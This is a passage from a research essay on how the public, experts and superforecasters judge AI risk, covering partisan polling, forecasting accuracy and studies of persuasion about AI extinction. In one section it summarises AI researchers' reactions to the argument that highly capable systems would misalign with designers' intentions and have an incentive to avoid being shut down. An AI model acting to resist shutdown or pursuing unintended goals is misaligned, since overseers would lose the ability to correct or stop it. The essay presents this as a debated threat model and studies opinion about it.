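Republicans used to be more worried about AI than Democrats. Pew Research Center's *Republicans, Democrats now equally concerned about AI in daily life* shows concern among Democrats rising from 31% in 2021 to 51% in 2025, while Republican concern fell by nine points after 2023. The parties were level by June 2025, but judging by later YouGov polls, Democrats then became the more worried party. These changes nearly cancel out among adults overall. In Pew Research Center's *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (2026), 52% of all adults were more concerned than excited in June 2026, the same share as in 2023.

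The gap in the March 2026 poll is smaller than the gaps in the other two 2026 polls, but YouGov's March question did not name AI. In the same poll, Democrats were far more concerned than Republicans about technology's effects on the environment (75% to 39%) and discrimination (70% to 44%), while Republicans were more concerned about its effects on moral values (75% to 63%). By September, independents stood between the parties in YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026), with 45% of them calling AI's risks very serious.

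These trends are hard to explain by fixed values. If egalitarians distrust industry and individualists defend it, as Kahan and colleagues found, Democrats should have been warier of AI from the beginning. But they were keener on developing it in Zhang and Dafoe's survey and less worried than Republicans in Pew's. Kahan and colleagues could answer that a risk has to acquire a political meaning before values affect how people see it, but then the signals that supply this meaning are a more important part of the explanation than the values.

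### Whether politicians led or followed

Politicians' views on AI differed somewhat by party before the public's fears did. Hatz and colleagues found that Republican local officials were less supportive of regulating AI than Democratic ones in both 2022 and 2023. The gap may have been shrinking, though, since a majority of the Republicans supported regulation by 2023.

State legislators initially agreed more across party lines. Jacobson, Schiff and Schiff (2026), in *How New Issues Become Polarized*, surveyed 129 of them in late 2021 and early 2022 and studied how Idaho, Colorado and Illinois passed laws on AI. Only about 2% of the legislators they invited took part, but the case studies are consistent with the survey. Members of both parties could support AI bills because neither party had a settled position, and sponsors called on academics whom both sides found credible. Sponsors also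 framed bills around subjects, such as insurance pricing, that could be kept separate from older fights over policing or race. Jacobson and colleagues think this agreement weakened as lobbying became more organised and legislators moved on to stricter rules.

The clearest sign that voters follow political leaders is in views of AI companies. The Washington Times (2026) reports an Axios Harris poll in which Democrats and Republicans viewed these companies about equally favourably in 2024. Two years later, Republicans viewed them more favourably and Democrats much less favourably. In between, a Republican administration took office, promoted AI and reversed earlier federal oversight. The timing suggests that voters followed the White House, but doesn't prove it, because AI also changed a great deal in those two years.

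Leaders cannot account for the whole trend. Democrats' concern on Pew's question rose 15 points between 2021 and 2023, before views of the companies diverged. Tech Brew (2025) links the general rise in concern during those years to the release of ChatGPT, which put AI in the news for everyone.

Some Democrats may also fear AI more because they distrust the people now in charge of it. In YouGov's March poll, 50% of Republicans but only 29% of Democrats trusted the US government to use technology responsibly. Pew Research Center's *In a shift, Democrats are now more skeptical than the GOP* (2026) found that Democrats had also become less confident than Republicans in the government's ability to regulate AI. If this distrust is the main reason, Democratic concern should fall and Republican concern should rise when a Democrat next becomes president, even if the technology and what each party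 says about extinction stay the same.

The parties remain much closer on what to do about AI. ScienceBlog's *Most Americans Think AI Will Make Their Lives Worse* describes a 2026 survey in which about two-thirds of Americans thought the government had done too little about AI, with hardly any difference between parties. In 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a provision that would have limited AI regulation, according to the Cobb County Courier's *Poll finds bipartisan agreement on a key issue*. Climate change is different. Kahan and colleagues argued that individualists doubt environmental dangers because accepting them would justify restrictions on industry. Many Republicans seem to want restrictions on AI even though they are less afraid of it, so resistance to regulation is unlikely to explain their lower fear.

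### Whether graduates are further apart

If concern about AI follows the same pattern as concern about climate change, Democratic graduates should be more worried than other Democrats, and Republican graduates less worried than other Republicans. Quinnipiac's March 2026 poll found a 21-point gap in strong concern between the parties, but only a one-point gap between graduates and non-graduates. The one-point gap could mean that education has opposite effects in the two parties that cancel out, or that it has no effect in either.

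Choosing between these possibilities requires results for each party at each level of education, and an ordinary poll is too small to measure these precisely. Suppose a pollster interviews 250 graduates and 250 non-graduates from each of two parties. With answers near 50%, the margin of error for each group is about six points. The margin on the difference between the party gap among graduates and the party gap among non-graduates is about 12 points, so the poll would often miss a gap that was ten points wider among graduates. Combining several polls that asked the same question would solve this problem, since four times as many respondents would halve the margin.

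If graduates learn their side's position sooner than non-graduates, the party gap should have opened first among graduates, then among non-graduates as the positions became widely known. YouGov asked the same question about AI ending humanity in 2023 and 2026, so its data on individual respondents could show whether the 19-point rise among liberals was larger among those with degrees.

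## Who judged better when events could settle it

Polls can show which group worries more about a danger, but not which group judges it more accurately. To compare accuracy, researchers need cases where the death toll is known or the forecast date has passed. Such cases exist for ordinary causes of death, the first year of COVID-19, and the short-term questions in a large forecasting tournament on threats to humanity.

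### Scoring a forecast

A single dry day doesn't prove that a forecaster was wrong to give a 70% chance of rain, so researchers look at many forecasts together. As Wright, Bolger and Rowe explain in *Expert Judgement of Probability and Risk*, forecasters are well calibrated if it rains on about 70% of the days when they gave a 70% chance. But if it rains on 30% of days, someone who says 30% every morning is perfectly calibrated and still can't tell anyone which days are more likely to be wet.

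The Brier score also rewards forecasters for telling wet days from dry ones. It is the average squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't:

*Brier score = average of (forecast − outcome)²*

A perfect score is 0. Suppose a forecaster gives a 70% chance of rain on each of ten days, and it rains on seven. Each wet day adds (0.7 − 1)² = 0.09 and each dry day adds (0.7 − 0)² = 0.49, so the score is (7 × 0.09 + 3 × 0.49) ÷ 10 = 0.21. Someone who said 50% every day, claiming no knowledge of whether it would rain, would score 0.25. Someone who said 90% every day would also score 0.25, because being too sure would cancel the benefit of knowing that rain was likely.

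Forecasting tournaments use Brier scores to identify superforecasters, generalists who keep beating other participants. *The Reasoning Under Uncertainty Trap* (2024) gives a score of 0.146 for superforecasters' combined forecasts, about a quarter lower than the 0.195 for those of regular forecasters.

### Causes of death

The best-known evidence that experts judge risks more accurately is the 1979 study of 30 hazards. The experts' risk ratings correlated at 0.92 with annual deaths, compared with 0.50 to 0.62 for the three lay groups. But there were only 15 experts, and Wright and colleagues point out that the researchers asked everyone to rate "risk" without saying they would check the answers against death rates. Lay people who considered dread or lack of control part of risk would have done badly even if they had known every death rate.

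Lay people still answered poorly when Slovic and colleagues asked them directly about deaths. They thought that accidents killed as many Americans as disease, although disease killed about 15 times as many. They were also far too confident. When they gave odds of 100 to 1 that they had correctly picked the more common of two causes of death, they were right 73% of the time. When they gave odds of a million to 1 or higher, they were right 90% of the time.

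Experts can be just as overconfident. Slovic and colleagues describe a test in which seven internationally known engineers predicted how high an embankment could rise before its clay foundation failed. Each gave a range meant to have a 50% chance of containing the true height, but none of the seven ranges contained it.

Wright, Bolger and Rowe (2002), in *An empirical test of the relative validity of expert and lay judgements of risk*, designed a fairer comparison. They compared life insurance underwriters, whose job is to judge people's chances of dying, with university students, and asked directly how often people die of various causes. The underwriters did better on several measures, but only slightly. Both groups ranked the causes fairly well but overestimated how likely people were to die of them. The students were no worse at directly estimating the likelihood of death from each cause.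 The underwriters' clearest advantage was in judging how many times more deaths one cause produced than another.

Wright and colleagues think the underwriters learned little because they seldom found out whether they had been right. Their trainers marked them on how closely they agreed with senior colleagues, and a customer they had wrongly accepted might not die until 20 years into the policy. Weather forecasters, who find out the next day, are very well calibrated. Feedback also has to matter to the person receiving it. Blackjack dealers see thousands of hands a week, yet they were no better than lay people at judging how often certain hands occur, perhaps because they had no reason to keep track.

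If this explanation is right, experts should have little advantage in estimating the probabilities of novel catastrophic risks, since they get almost no feedback. They may still know far more about how a disaster could happen. Wright and colleagues mention mad cow disease in Britain in the early 1990s, when experts poorly predicted how many people would die after eating infected beef. Politicians chose the expert predictions they needed to reassure a frightened public.

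### Warnings and reassurance before COVID-19

Experts had warned of a pandemic for years. In September 2019, a few months before COVID-19 emerged, the Global Preparedness Monitoring Board, a panel convened by the World Health Organization and the World Bank, said that a fast-moving respiratory disease could kill 50 to 80 million people. The board described the right kind of disaster, but it gave no probability, so nobody can score the warning. A panel that issued the same warning every year would eventually issue one shortly before a pandemic and appear to have predicted it.

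Early in 2020, some officials and commentators reassured the public about the coronavirus. On 22 January President Donald Trump said the United States had it totally under control. On 1 February the Surgeon General, Jerome Adams, wrote on Twitter that the risk was low for the coronavirus but high for flu. In a column at the end of February, Cass Sunstein, a Harvard law professor who has written a great deal about how people misjudge risk, accepted that nobody yet knew how large the threat was but argued that many people were more frightened than they had reason to be. Within a month he was defending costly restrictions.

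Adams was right that flu was the greater danger to Americans on the day he wrote, but a small number of cases is a poor guide to what will happen when an infection spreads unchecked. Fifteen cases that double every four days become almost half a million in 60 days (15 × 2¹⁵). Sunstein's column shows how education can mislead, because he applied a sound general lesson, that vivid dangers frighten people too much, to a case where fear was justified. Still, embarrassing quotations are easy to collect after a disaster, and people rarely remember reassurances that proved correct.

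### Forecasting the first year of the pandemic

*How well did experts and laypeople forecast the size of the COVID-19 pandemic?* (Recchia, Freeman and Spiegelhalter, 2021) compared the two groups more systematically. In April 2020 the researchers asked 140 experts and 2,086 lay people, all British, for four forecasts about the end of the year. For each forecast, participants also gave a range that they thought had a 75% chance of containing the true answer. The researchers separately analysed the 524 lay people who scored in the top quarter on a numeracy test.

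The table gives each group's median forecast, followed in brackets by the share of the group whose range contained the outcome.

| Forecast for the end of 2020 | Outcome | Experts | Most numerate lay people | All lay people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK deaths | 75,346 | 30,000 (36%) | 25,000 (16%) | 20,000 (10%) |
| UK infections | 6.4 million | 4 million (40%) | 800,000 (12%) | 250,000 (8%) |
| Deaths per 1,000 infections, worldwide | 4.55 | 10 (42%) | 30 (10%) | 50 (10%) |
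| Deaths per 1,000 infections, UK | 11.8 | 9.5 (57%) | 30 (27%) | 40 (20%) |

All three groups were overconfident on average, but the experts much less so. A well-calibrated person's ranges would contain three of the four outcomes on average. The experts' ranges contained 1.8, compared with 0.7 for the most numerate lay people and 0.5 for lay people in general.

Lay people thought the disease was more than three times as deadly as it was in Britain, but expected only a small fraction of the infections that occurred. These errors partly cancelled out, so their forecasts of total deaths were not much worse than the experts'. The typical lay person was wrong about deaths by a factor of 3.8, compared with 2.5 for the typical expert. For infections, the factors were 25.5 and 3.2. Whether the public seemed alarmed or complacent would therefore have depended on whether a poll asked how deadly the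 virus was or how far it would spread.

The study did not compare people by education, but its numeracy results suggest that general ability is a poor substitute for knowing the subject. The ranges given by the most numerate lay people were much closer in quality to those of other lay people than to those of the experts. On deaths alone, the most numerate came closer to the experts, and one of the two measures of error showed no clear difference between the two groups. Recchia and colleagues think the experts may have done well on the death rates simply because they had seen early published estimates. If so, part of their advantage was knowing where to look, and a well-informed lay person could know that too.

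Recchia and colleagues also used "expert" broadly. They recruited the experts through social media, and only 19 were epidemiologists, while 65 were statisticians. Most were men, but adjusting for age and sex did not remove the experts' advantage.

By April, Britain was already in lockdown, so the study can't show who saw the pandemic coming. Two surveys from March 2020 come a little closer. *Predicting the COVID-19 Pandemic* surveyed healthcare workers and other people in Britain. Both groups badly underestimated how large the pandemic would be and how long it would last, although the healthcare workers did better. It suggests that unclear communication by government officials may have been partly responsible. In the other survey, conducted in Germany in mid-March, half of the respondents expected fewer deaths by the end of the year than the country had recorded 16 days later.

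Specialists in modelling epidemics also made large mistakes. *An expert judgment model to predict early stages of the COVID-19 pandemic* (McAndrew and Reich, 2022) describes 13 surveys of such specialists in the United States between February and May 2020. Recchia and colleagues checked some of the results. In mid-March, 18 modellers collectively gave an 80% chance that the country would have reported between 10,500 and 81,500 cases by 29 March. It reported 139,061, which was above the highest number that 15 of the 18 had thought possible.

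The same modellers did better at forecasting deaths for the whole year. They gave an 80% chance that between 195,000 and 1.2 million Americans would die of COVID-19 in 2020, and 379,705 did. Two weeks after that survey, scientists in the US administration announced an estimate with an upper limit of 240,000. Anyone who relied on the official estimate would have been less prepared than someone who had seen the modellers' wide range.

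Experts sometimes overestimate danger as well as underestimate it. Recchia and colleagues cite a review of published forecasts for the 2014 Ebola outbreak, in which four of seven "best case" predictions were higher than the actual death toll. Experts' more consistent fault is giving ranges that are too narrow. The psychologist Philip Tetlock found that the experts journalists interviewed most were more overconfident about geopolitics, so the public may hear more from experts with this fault.

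Practice at forecasting can sometimes make up for a lack of specialist knowledge. On several questions about COVID-19, users of the forecasting website Metaculus seem to have forecast better than infectious-disease modellers. But in early May 2020, the modellers' median forecast of US deaths that year, 256,000, was closer to the actual number than the Metaculus users' 197,000. *Forecasting the spatial spread of an Ebola epidemic in real time* summarises two European studies that compared human forecasters with groups of computer models. The humans did better on COVID-19 cases and worse on deaths, even when the researchers counted only self-described experts.

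### A tournament about human extinction

The Forecasting Research Institute's Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament brought together 169 participants from June to October 2022. About half were superforecasters, people with demonstrated forecasting skill, and the others were mostly experts on AI, nuclear war, pandemics or climate change.

*The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) describes how participants in the tournament first made forecasts alone, then discussed them online in separate groups of superforecasters and experts. The organisers then merged each group of superforecasters with a group of experts, and the merged groups debated the forecasts again and revised them. Participants typically spent dozens of hours on this, far more time than respondents spend thinking about an opinion poll.

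The organisers could not reward participants in 2022 for being right about 2100, so they paid bonuses for giving persuasive reasons and for accurately predicting what the other participants would say. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* reports that the best predictors of other people's views gave lower probabilities of disaster. Their skill at predicting others may be a sign of good judgement, but it could also mean only that they understood the group well.

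These were the median estimates for the period up to 2100:

| Event | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe killing at least a tenth of humanity | 9% | 20% |
| Human extinction from any cause | 1% | 6% |
| Human extinction caused by AI | 0.38% | 3% (AI experts) |

The two groups were closest on nuclear war and furthest apart on AI. According to Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament*, the organisers had hoped that knowledgeable people and skilled forecasters would learn from each other and agree on good estimates. But *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that after four months of discussion neither side had materially changed the other's views, even though participants had a financial incentive to share their best arguments.

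Part of the disagreement may come from who joined the tournament and who stayed. About 42% of the experts had attended an effective altruism meeting, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. The experts also dropped out more often (51% against 19%), so those who stayed may have been unusually interested in existential risk. The 3% estimate is therefore weak evidence of what AI experts in general think, although it is close to the 5% median in AI Impacts' much larger survey.

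The format may also have made persuasion difficult. Some participants later complained that replies to their written comments often took more than a week, by which time they had forgotten the details. The failure to agree is some evidence that the dispute does not rest on a few facts that one side had missed, but weaker evidence that no discussion could resolve it.

### How the short-term forecasts turned out

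By 2025, the outcomes of 38 of the tournament's 172 questions were known. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* reports that superforecasters and experts answering questions in their own fields were about equally accurate.

Both groups underestimated progress in AI, but the superforecasters underestimated it more. The table shows the probability each group gave to what happened.

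| AI result | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH, a set of competition problems | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU, a test of many academic subjects | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY, a test of reading long texts | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

Both groups overestimated progress in climate technology, and the experts were further off. Experts forecast that machines would remove 0.60 million tonnes of carbon dioxide a year from the air by 2024, and superforecasters forecast 0.32 million. The actual figure was 0.01 million. Experts also expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost less than superforecasters did, and it cost more than either group had forecast. The experts may have expected faster change in both AI and climate technology, which made their forecasts more accurate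 on AI but less accurate on climate. If so, their better results on AI are weaker evidence of special insight than they appear.

The Institute also put questions to a sample of educated members of the public. They scored 1.82 standard deviations below the median tournament participant, which is roughly the difference between an average performer and someone in the bottom 3%. However, the tournament participants had also spent much longer on their answers. Education without expertise or forecasting practice evidently does not make people good at such questions. The results don't show whether educated people do better than other lay people, because the sample included only the educated.

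Most of the individual forecasters did worse than two simple rules, one assuming that nothing would change and the other that current trends would continue. Many of the questions concerned unlikely events that did not happen or quantities that change slowly, and both rules work well for those. The median of all participants' forecasts was also more accurate than a typical individual's, by about one standard deviation.

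Superforecasters have since raised their expectations of AI. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports a survey from April and May 2026 that repeated a question from summer 2025. Panellists predicted AI's importance by 2040 on a ten-point scale, where 7 is comparable to credit cards, 8 to electricity and 9 to agriculture. Among people who answered both times, superforecasters' average rose from 7.50 to 7.89, experts' from 7.86 to 8.06 and the public's only from 7.18 to 7.25.

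Superforecasters and experts now largely agree on when artificial general intelligence might arrive. The median member of each group gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that it existed. To qualify, AI had to outperform 90% of professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation at no more than five times the cost. Assuming this happens, the median expert expected it in 2050 and the median superforecaster in 2047.

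Superforecasters also expected faster progress in the near term. They thought that by 2028 AI would complete, with 80% success, software tasks that take a human expert eight hours. Experts said 2030 and the public said 2037. All three groups expected AI to manage tasks of three to four hours by the end of 2026, but Anthropic's Mythos model reached three hours and six minutes before the survey closed. If the eight-hour forecasts also prove too cautious, the public's will have been the least accurate.

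### Why accuracy so far says little about extinction

The Forecasting Research Institute compared participants' scores on the tournament's 38 questions with their estimates of existential risk and found correlations that were all close to zero. The scores therefore give little reason to trust the long-term estimates of worried forecasters over those of unworried ones, or the reverse.

Short-term questions separate the two sides poorly because people can agree about the next few years and still disagree about the end of the century. In the tournament, the participants most and least concerned about AI gave similar forecasts on 45 shorter-term indicators, so the results can do little to show which group judged better.

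Short-term tests may also favor a habit that fails for unprecedented events. Someone who always predicts that nothing dramatic will happen will usually score well, as the no-change rule did, but would not have expected a pandemic in 2020 and would give extinction a low probability whether or not the danger was real. Superforecasters do much more than apply this rule, but their record comes mostly from questions about the next year or two, where the rule is hard to beat.

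Even waiting until 2100 would do little to show whether superforecasters or experts had better judged the risk of extinction from AI. Suppose an observer in 2022 thought the true chance was equally likely to be the superforecasters' 0.38% or the experts' 3%. Survival was 99.62% likely on the first figure and 97% likely on the second, so if humanity survives, Bayes' rule gives the superforecasters' figure a probability of 0.9962 ÷ (0.9962 + 0.97), or 50.7%, up from 50%. Extinction would favor the experts' figure, but nobody would be alive to compare the forecasts.

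The results on AI progress are more relevant, but they bear on only part of the disagreement. A forecast of extinction from AI combines the chance that extremely capable AI will exist with the chance that it would then kill everyone:

*P(extinction from AI) = P(very capable AI) × P(extinction if it exists)*

Suppose a sceptic puts the chance that very capable AI arrives at 20% and the chance that it would then cause a catastrophe at 2%, for a total risk of 0.4%. A worried expert puts them at 75% and 4%, for a total of 3%. If very capable AI arrives, both will replace their first number with 100%, which raises the sceptic's total to 2% and the expert's to 4%. The expert's total will then be twice the sceptic's, down from 7.5 times, but they will still disagree about what such a system would do.

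The superforecasters' own answers followed this pattern. When the organisers asked them to assume that AI of this kind would arrive by 2070, they more than quadrupled their estimate of extinction by 2100, to about 1%. They now expect advances in AI sooner, so it seems they should also raise their estimates of extinction to be consistent, though not necessarily as far as the experts' 3%.

The Forecasting Research Institute has looked for more informative short-term questions. It brought together two groups, 22 people in all, one of which put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 at 20% and the other at 0.12%. Together they searched for events that could happen by 2030 and would change their minds the most. Such a question can be useful even if it does not concern a catastrophe, as long as the two sides expect different answers and say beforehand how much each answer would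 change their minds.

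## Which arguments and messengers change minds

Participants in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament hardly changed their views after four months of debate, and the same was true of the machine-learning experts in Field's survey after a few minutes of reading. Other audiences have been easier to persuade. How persuadable people appear also depends on whether researchers ask them about probability, concern or readiness to act.

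### A talk at Harvard

On 11 March 2026 Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, spoke at Harvard for about 13 minutes on *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the book he wrote with Eliezer Yudkowsky. Greg Kestin, who teaches in Harvard's physics department, then questioned him for 35 minutes and raised counterarguments, including that language models learn from human writing and so may be better able to understand human goals than earlier kinds of AI.

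About 180 people attended the event. Before and after it, Kestin and Soares asked how likely AI was to cause human extinction or similarly severe disempowerment if companies developed it largely unimpeded. They could match both answers for 89 people, whose median estimate rose from 50% to 70%.

The rise in the median from 50% to 70% exaggerates how far people moved. Attendees chose from seven ranges, and these figures are the midpoints of two neighbouring ones (40–60% and 60–80%), so a few changed answers can move the median by 20 points. The mean rose from 50.5% to 56.9%, and 61% of people chose the same range both times.

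People who knew less about the subject moved more:

| Prior familiarity | People | Moved up | Moved down | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 points |
| Moderate | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 points |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 points |
| Expert, by their own account | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 points |

All these groups started with similar estimates, so the newcomers weren't simply catching up. The experts probably heard little new. Kestin and Soares suggest that the experts may also have been better able to appreciate the counterarguments.

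None of the ten experts became more worried, and only two became less worried. If each had been as likely as a newcomer to become more worried, the chance of none doing so would be about 1 in 10,000 (0.4¹⁰). If they had been as likely to do so as the people who knew a great deal, the chance would be about 8%. The experts therefore responded less than the newcomers, but ten experts are too few to show whether they differed from other well-informed people.

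The audience was also unusual. Its members had chosen to attend a talk with an alarming title, and 93% agreed with the CAIS statement before the talk began, compared with about 40% of Harvard undergraduates two years earlier. Most worked outside academia or had retired. They were probably well educated, but the survey had no question about degrees.

Kestin and Soares had no control group, so they cannot separate the effect of the arguments from the effect of answering the same question twice or wanting to agree with the speaker. Forty people answered only the first survey, and some of them may have left unconvinced. Soares also had an interest in the result, since he was measuring the success of his own talk. The results are reasonable evidence that a talk can raise the estimates of interested newcomers for at least an evening, but they provide little evidence about graduates who would never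 have attended.

### Catastrophe stories and present harms

Critics often complain that warnings about extinction from AI distract people from the harm it already does. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested this in three experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. They randomly assigned participants to read the headlines and opening lines of five stories about AI catastrophe, present harms such as biased decisions, or AI's benefits. A control group read none.

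The catastrophe headlines raised ratings of AI's capability to cause existential harm by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and by 0.25 in the third. Both effects are modest, but random assignment makes them better evidence than the larger shift at Harvard.

Concern about present harms did not consistently fall. In the first experiment, people who read about catastrophe also rated AI 0.18 points more capable of causing present harms. In the second, those who read about catastrophe thought present harms would matter less if they occurred, by 0.42 points on a ten-point scale. That drop was of borderline statistical significance after Hoes and Gilardi corrected for testing multiple hypotheses, and it did not recur in the third and largest experiment.

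*Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, a press release from the researchers' university, the University of Zurich, emphasises that people worry more about present harms. People did think present harms were more likely than existential ones. But they thought both would have about the same impact if they happened, which is odd because an existential harm could kill everybody. Like the Germans who gave the destruction of humanity a mild rating, they may not have pictured it in any detail.

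Longer texts can also change opinions. Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, gave 97 Americans excerpts from three articles about the catastrophic risks of AI. Afterwards the readers took a more negative view of AI's effect on society and had less confidence in safety testing. The result on whether humans could lose control of AI was inconclusive. The finding about society is the firmest, because readers answered the same question before and after reading. The questions on testing and control changed between the two surveys, which may partly explain those results.

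In the main part of the study, 718 other people read neutral articles about AI. Some versions described AI in human terms, such as by referring to how language models "think", and others avoided such language. The wording had little effect on readers' opinions. Hou and colleagues conclude that the content of a text about AI may matter more than its style.

### Concern and mobilisation

Campaigners usually want people to act as well as worry. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, looked for the messages most likely to make people sign a petition or contact their representative. They wrote 18 messages, three on each of six themes, and tested them on 1,063 Americans in October 2025. In each of 15 rounds, participants saw four messages and picked the most and least compelling.

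Of the six themes, messages about jobs did best, followed by messages about children. Messages about weapons of mass destruction had modest appeal. Extinction came last overall and was worst or second worst in most groups, though it came fourth among people aged 18 to 24. Trippenbach and colleagues suggest that people avoid reminders of death, underestimate exponential growth and find it hard to care about dangers unlike anything in their own lives. They did not test these explanations.

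Forcing people to choose shows which message they prefer, but not how well any message works. Suppose a message about jobs would persuade 12 readers in 100 to sign a petition, and one about extinction would persuade 11. If most readers sensed that the first was slightly stronger, the extinction message could lose nearly every comparison while being almost as effective. The researchers did not check whether anyone signed a petition, so the winning message could also persuade nobody. Their focus groups give some reason for doubt, because people cared a great deal about jobs but seldom saw losing one as a political matter, and often thought it was up to them to retrain.

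Because each theme had only three messages, one bad message can also greatly lower a theme's average. A line about an AI therapist that made its user "doubt what's even real" lowered the average for mental health. Trippenbach and colleagues work for campaigning, communications and policy organisations, but they take extinction risk seriously and write that early warnings of it moved them to act, so any bias they had should have favoured the extinction messages.

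The Zurich experiments and the message test measured different things, so their findings on whether to talk about catastrophe may not conflict. Hoes and Gilardi measured concern, while Trippenbach and colleagues measured which reason for acting people found strongest. Ruth, the invented accountant, could read the Zurich headlines, decide that AI is more dangerous than she had thought, and still choose a message about jobs as the better reason to write to her senator. This would fit the low salience of AI in other polls. Hoes and Gilardi also asked some participants about signing a petition for responsible AI development, which would allow a closer comparison, but their article concentrates on the ratings of risk.

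Some educated people may be easier to mobilise. In June 2025 the Seismic Foundation, where Trippenbach and Scala work, surveyed about 2,000 people in each of five countries and sorted them into 20 groups by their answers. Members of one group, which Seismic called "Tech-Positive Urbanites", tend to be highly educated and use AI enthusiastically, but they worry acutely about its risks and join protests more often than other people in their countries. Quinnipiac found the same mixture of hope and fear among American graduates. Seismic chose to highlight the group partly because its members are politically active, so the group's existence doesn't show that education makes people act.

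### Why people reject the CAIS statement

Knowing people's objections can help identify which arguments might persuade them. Rethink Priorities' *Why some people disagree with the CAIS statement on AI* reports a 2023 survey of about 1,100 Americans. The researchers categorised the explanations of the 342 who disagreed, and could put one answer in several categories.

| Reason for disagreeing | Share |
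|---|---|
| Other priorities matter more | 36% |
| AI will not cause extinction | 23.4% |
| AI is not a threat yet | 21.6% |
| People will control AI | 8.8% |
| AI brings benefits | 8.8% |
| AI is not capable of causing harm | 5% |
| The fear comes from science fiction | 2.9% |

Fewer than a quarter said that AI would not cause extinction. Many objected to the statement's comparison of AI with pandemics and nuclear war. One respondent wrote that AI was "not nuclear war bad". A campaigner who dropped the comparison might win some of these people over, although others had climate change in mind, which the statement does not mention.

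Younger people were more likely than older people to cite other priorities (43.3% vs. 27.8%), which may help explain why Harvard undergraduates agreed with the statement less often than voters did. But Rethink Priorities found the age difference in an exploratory analysis and recommends confirming it in a larger sample.

The people who said "not yet" mostly weren't worried because AI was still weak, but they didn't explain why the problem could wait. One complained that Siri could not take dictation reliably. Progress since 2023 has weakened that complaint, so these people may be among the most likely to have changed their minds. An argument about how long preparation takes might also have persuaded them.

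The percentages are rough, because Rethink Priorities did not weight the sample to match the population. People also do not always know why they hold an opinion, so someone who says that AI can be switched off may find another objection once a campaigner answers that one.

### Persuading AI researchers

In February and March 2022, Vael Gates interviewed 97 AI researchers, nearly all of whom had submitted papers to leading conferences. *Draft quantitative analysis of interviews with 97 AI researchers* (Shermohammed and Gates, 2023) summarises their reactions to two arguments: that highly intelligent systems will fail to pursue exactly what their designers intended, and that they will have an incentive to avoid being shut down.

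Researchers were split on both arguments. Those who rejected the first often expected engineers to solve the problem during normal development, or to catch faults in testing before release. Some said that humans have conflicting aims too, and that perfect alignment is unnecessary. Those who rejected the second mostly thought that designers would not give a system goals that created such an incentive, or that people or other AI systems would supervise it.

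Many of these replies assume that somebody competent will deal with the danger. Some members of the public made the same assumption when they told Rethink Priorities that AI would always remain under human control, as did a British parliamentarian who told García Martínez that a company's board would stop any unacceptable project. Evidence about how companies and regulators behave might therefore persuade people more than another explanation of how AI could go wrong.

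Five to six months later, 51% of the researchers reported that the interview had a lasting effect on their beliefs, and 15% said it had led them to do something new at work. A long conversation may change minds where a short text does not, because the interviewer can answer each person's own objections. But the interviews had no control group, and some researchers may have told a friendly interviewer that the conversation mattered just to be polite. A lasting effect also doesn't necessarily mean more concern. The 15% figure is more convincing because it refers to actions, though these were also self-reported.

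People who accepted either argument usually also believed that humanity would build very advanced AI. In early 2022, 22% of the interviewees thought it never would. Progress in AI since then has probably removed that doubt for some researchers without anyone arguing with them.

The pilot study *What AI safety materials do ML researchers find compelling?* suggests that machine-learning researchers prefer introductions to AI safety that are technical and come from people in their own field. Twenty-eight researchers rated eight introductions. A series of posts by the machine-learning researcher Jacob Steinhardt came first, and a talk by Gates, who was involved in the study, came second. Joe Carlsmith's talk on existential risk from power-seeking AI came last. The researchers often complained of speculation, philosophy and an emphasis on fear, and asked for empirical evidence.

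Readers can like a text without being persuaded by it. The most popular pieces were also milder about extinction, so researchers may have liked them because agreeing with them required less of a change of mind. In Field's survey, experts found Stuart Russell's text the most convincing of the four readings, but it had no clearly greater effect than the others.

### Who delivers the warning

Leaders of AI companies have given some of the best-known warnings about AI, but most Americans have little or no trust in them. In a September 2026 Quinnipiac University poll, 45% of adults said they had no trust at all in these leaders, 29% said "not so much", and only 3% said they had a lot.

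Low trust need not make these leaders' warnings useless. Even a distrusted tobacco executive might be believed when saying that cigarettes are deadly, because the admission would hurt the business. But a warning about AI can also advertise how powerful a product is. García Martínez writes that parliamentarians sometimes raised this suspicion. She answered by pointing to people with less to gain, including Geoffrey Hinton, who left Google to speak freely, and employees who risked losing valuable shares by speaking out. Quinnipiac asked about trust in general, so it is unclear how many people discount a warning because of who gives it.

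Scientists might be better messengers, and campaigners often cite their agreement. García Martínez advises against telling a legislator that AI could cause extinction, because a campaigner lacks the authority to make the claim. Instead, she shows legislators the CAIS statement and lets them read the signatories' names, and in her experience they then want to know why these people are worried. Trippenbach and colleagues, however, found that on the themes of jobs and children, messages describing a concrete risk did better than appeals to consensus. Their test compared wordings for the general public, though, and legislators may care more about who else has taken a position.

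No experiment seems to isolate the effect of telling people what AI experts think about extinction. A simple one would give everybody the same argument and show a random half the names of scientists who accept it. The researchers would also have to decide what counts as the consensus. The CAIS statement shows that many eminent people take the danger seriously, but AI Impacts found that the median researcher put the risk at 5%. Someone who had never considered the question might find 5% shockingly high, while much of the Harvard audience, whose median estimate was 50%, would have had reason to lower its estimate. Like other elite cues, an expert consensus may also stop persuading one party's voters if they come to see the experts as belonging to the other side.

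### Briefing legislators

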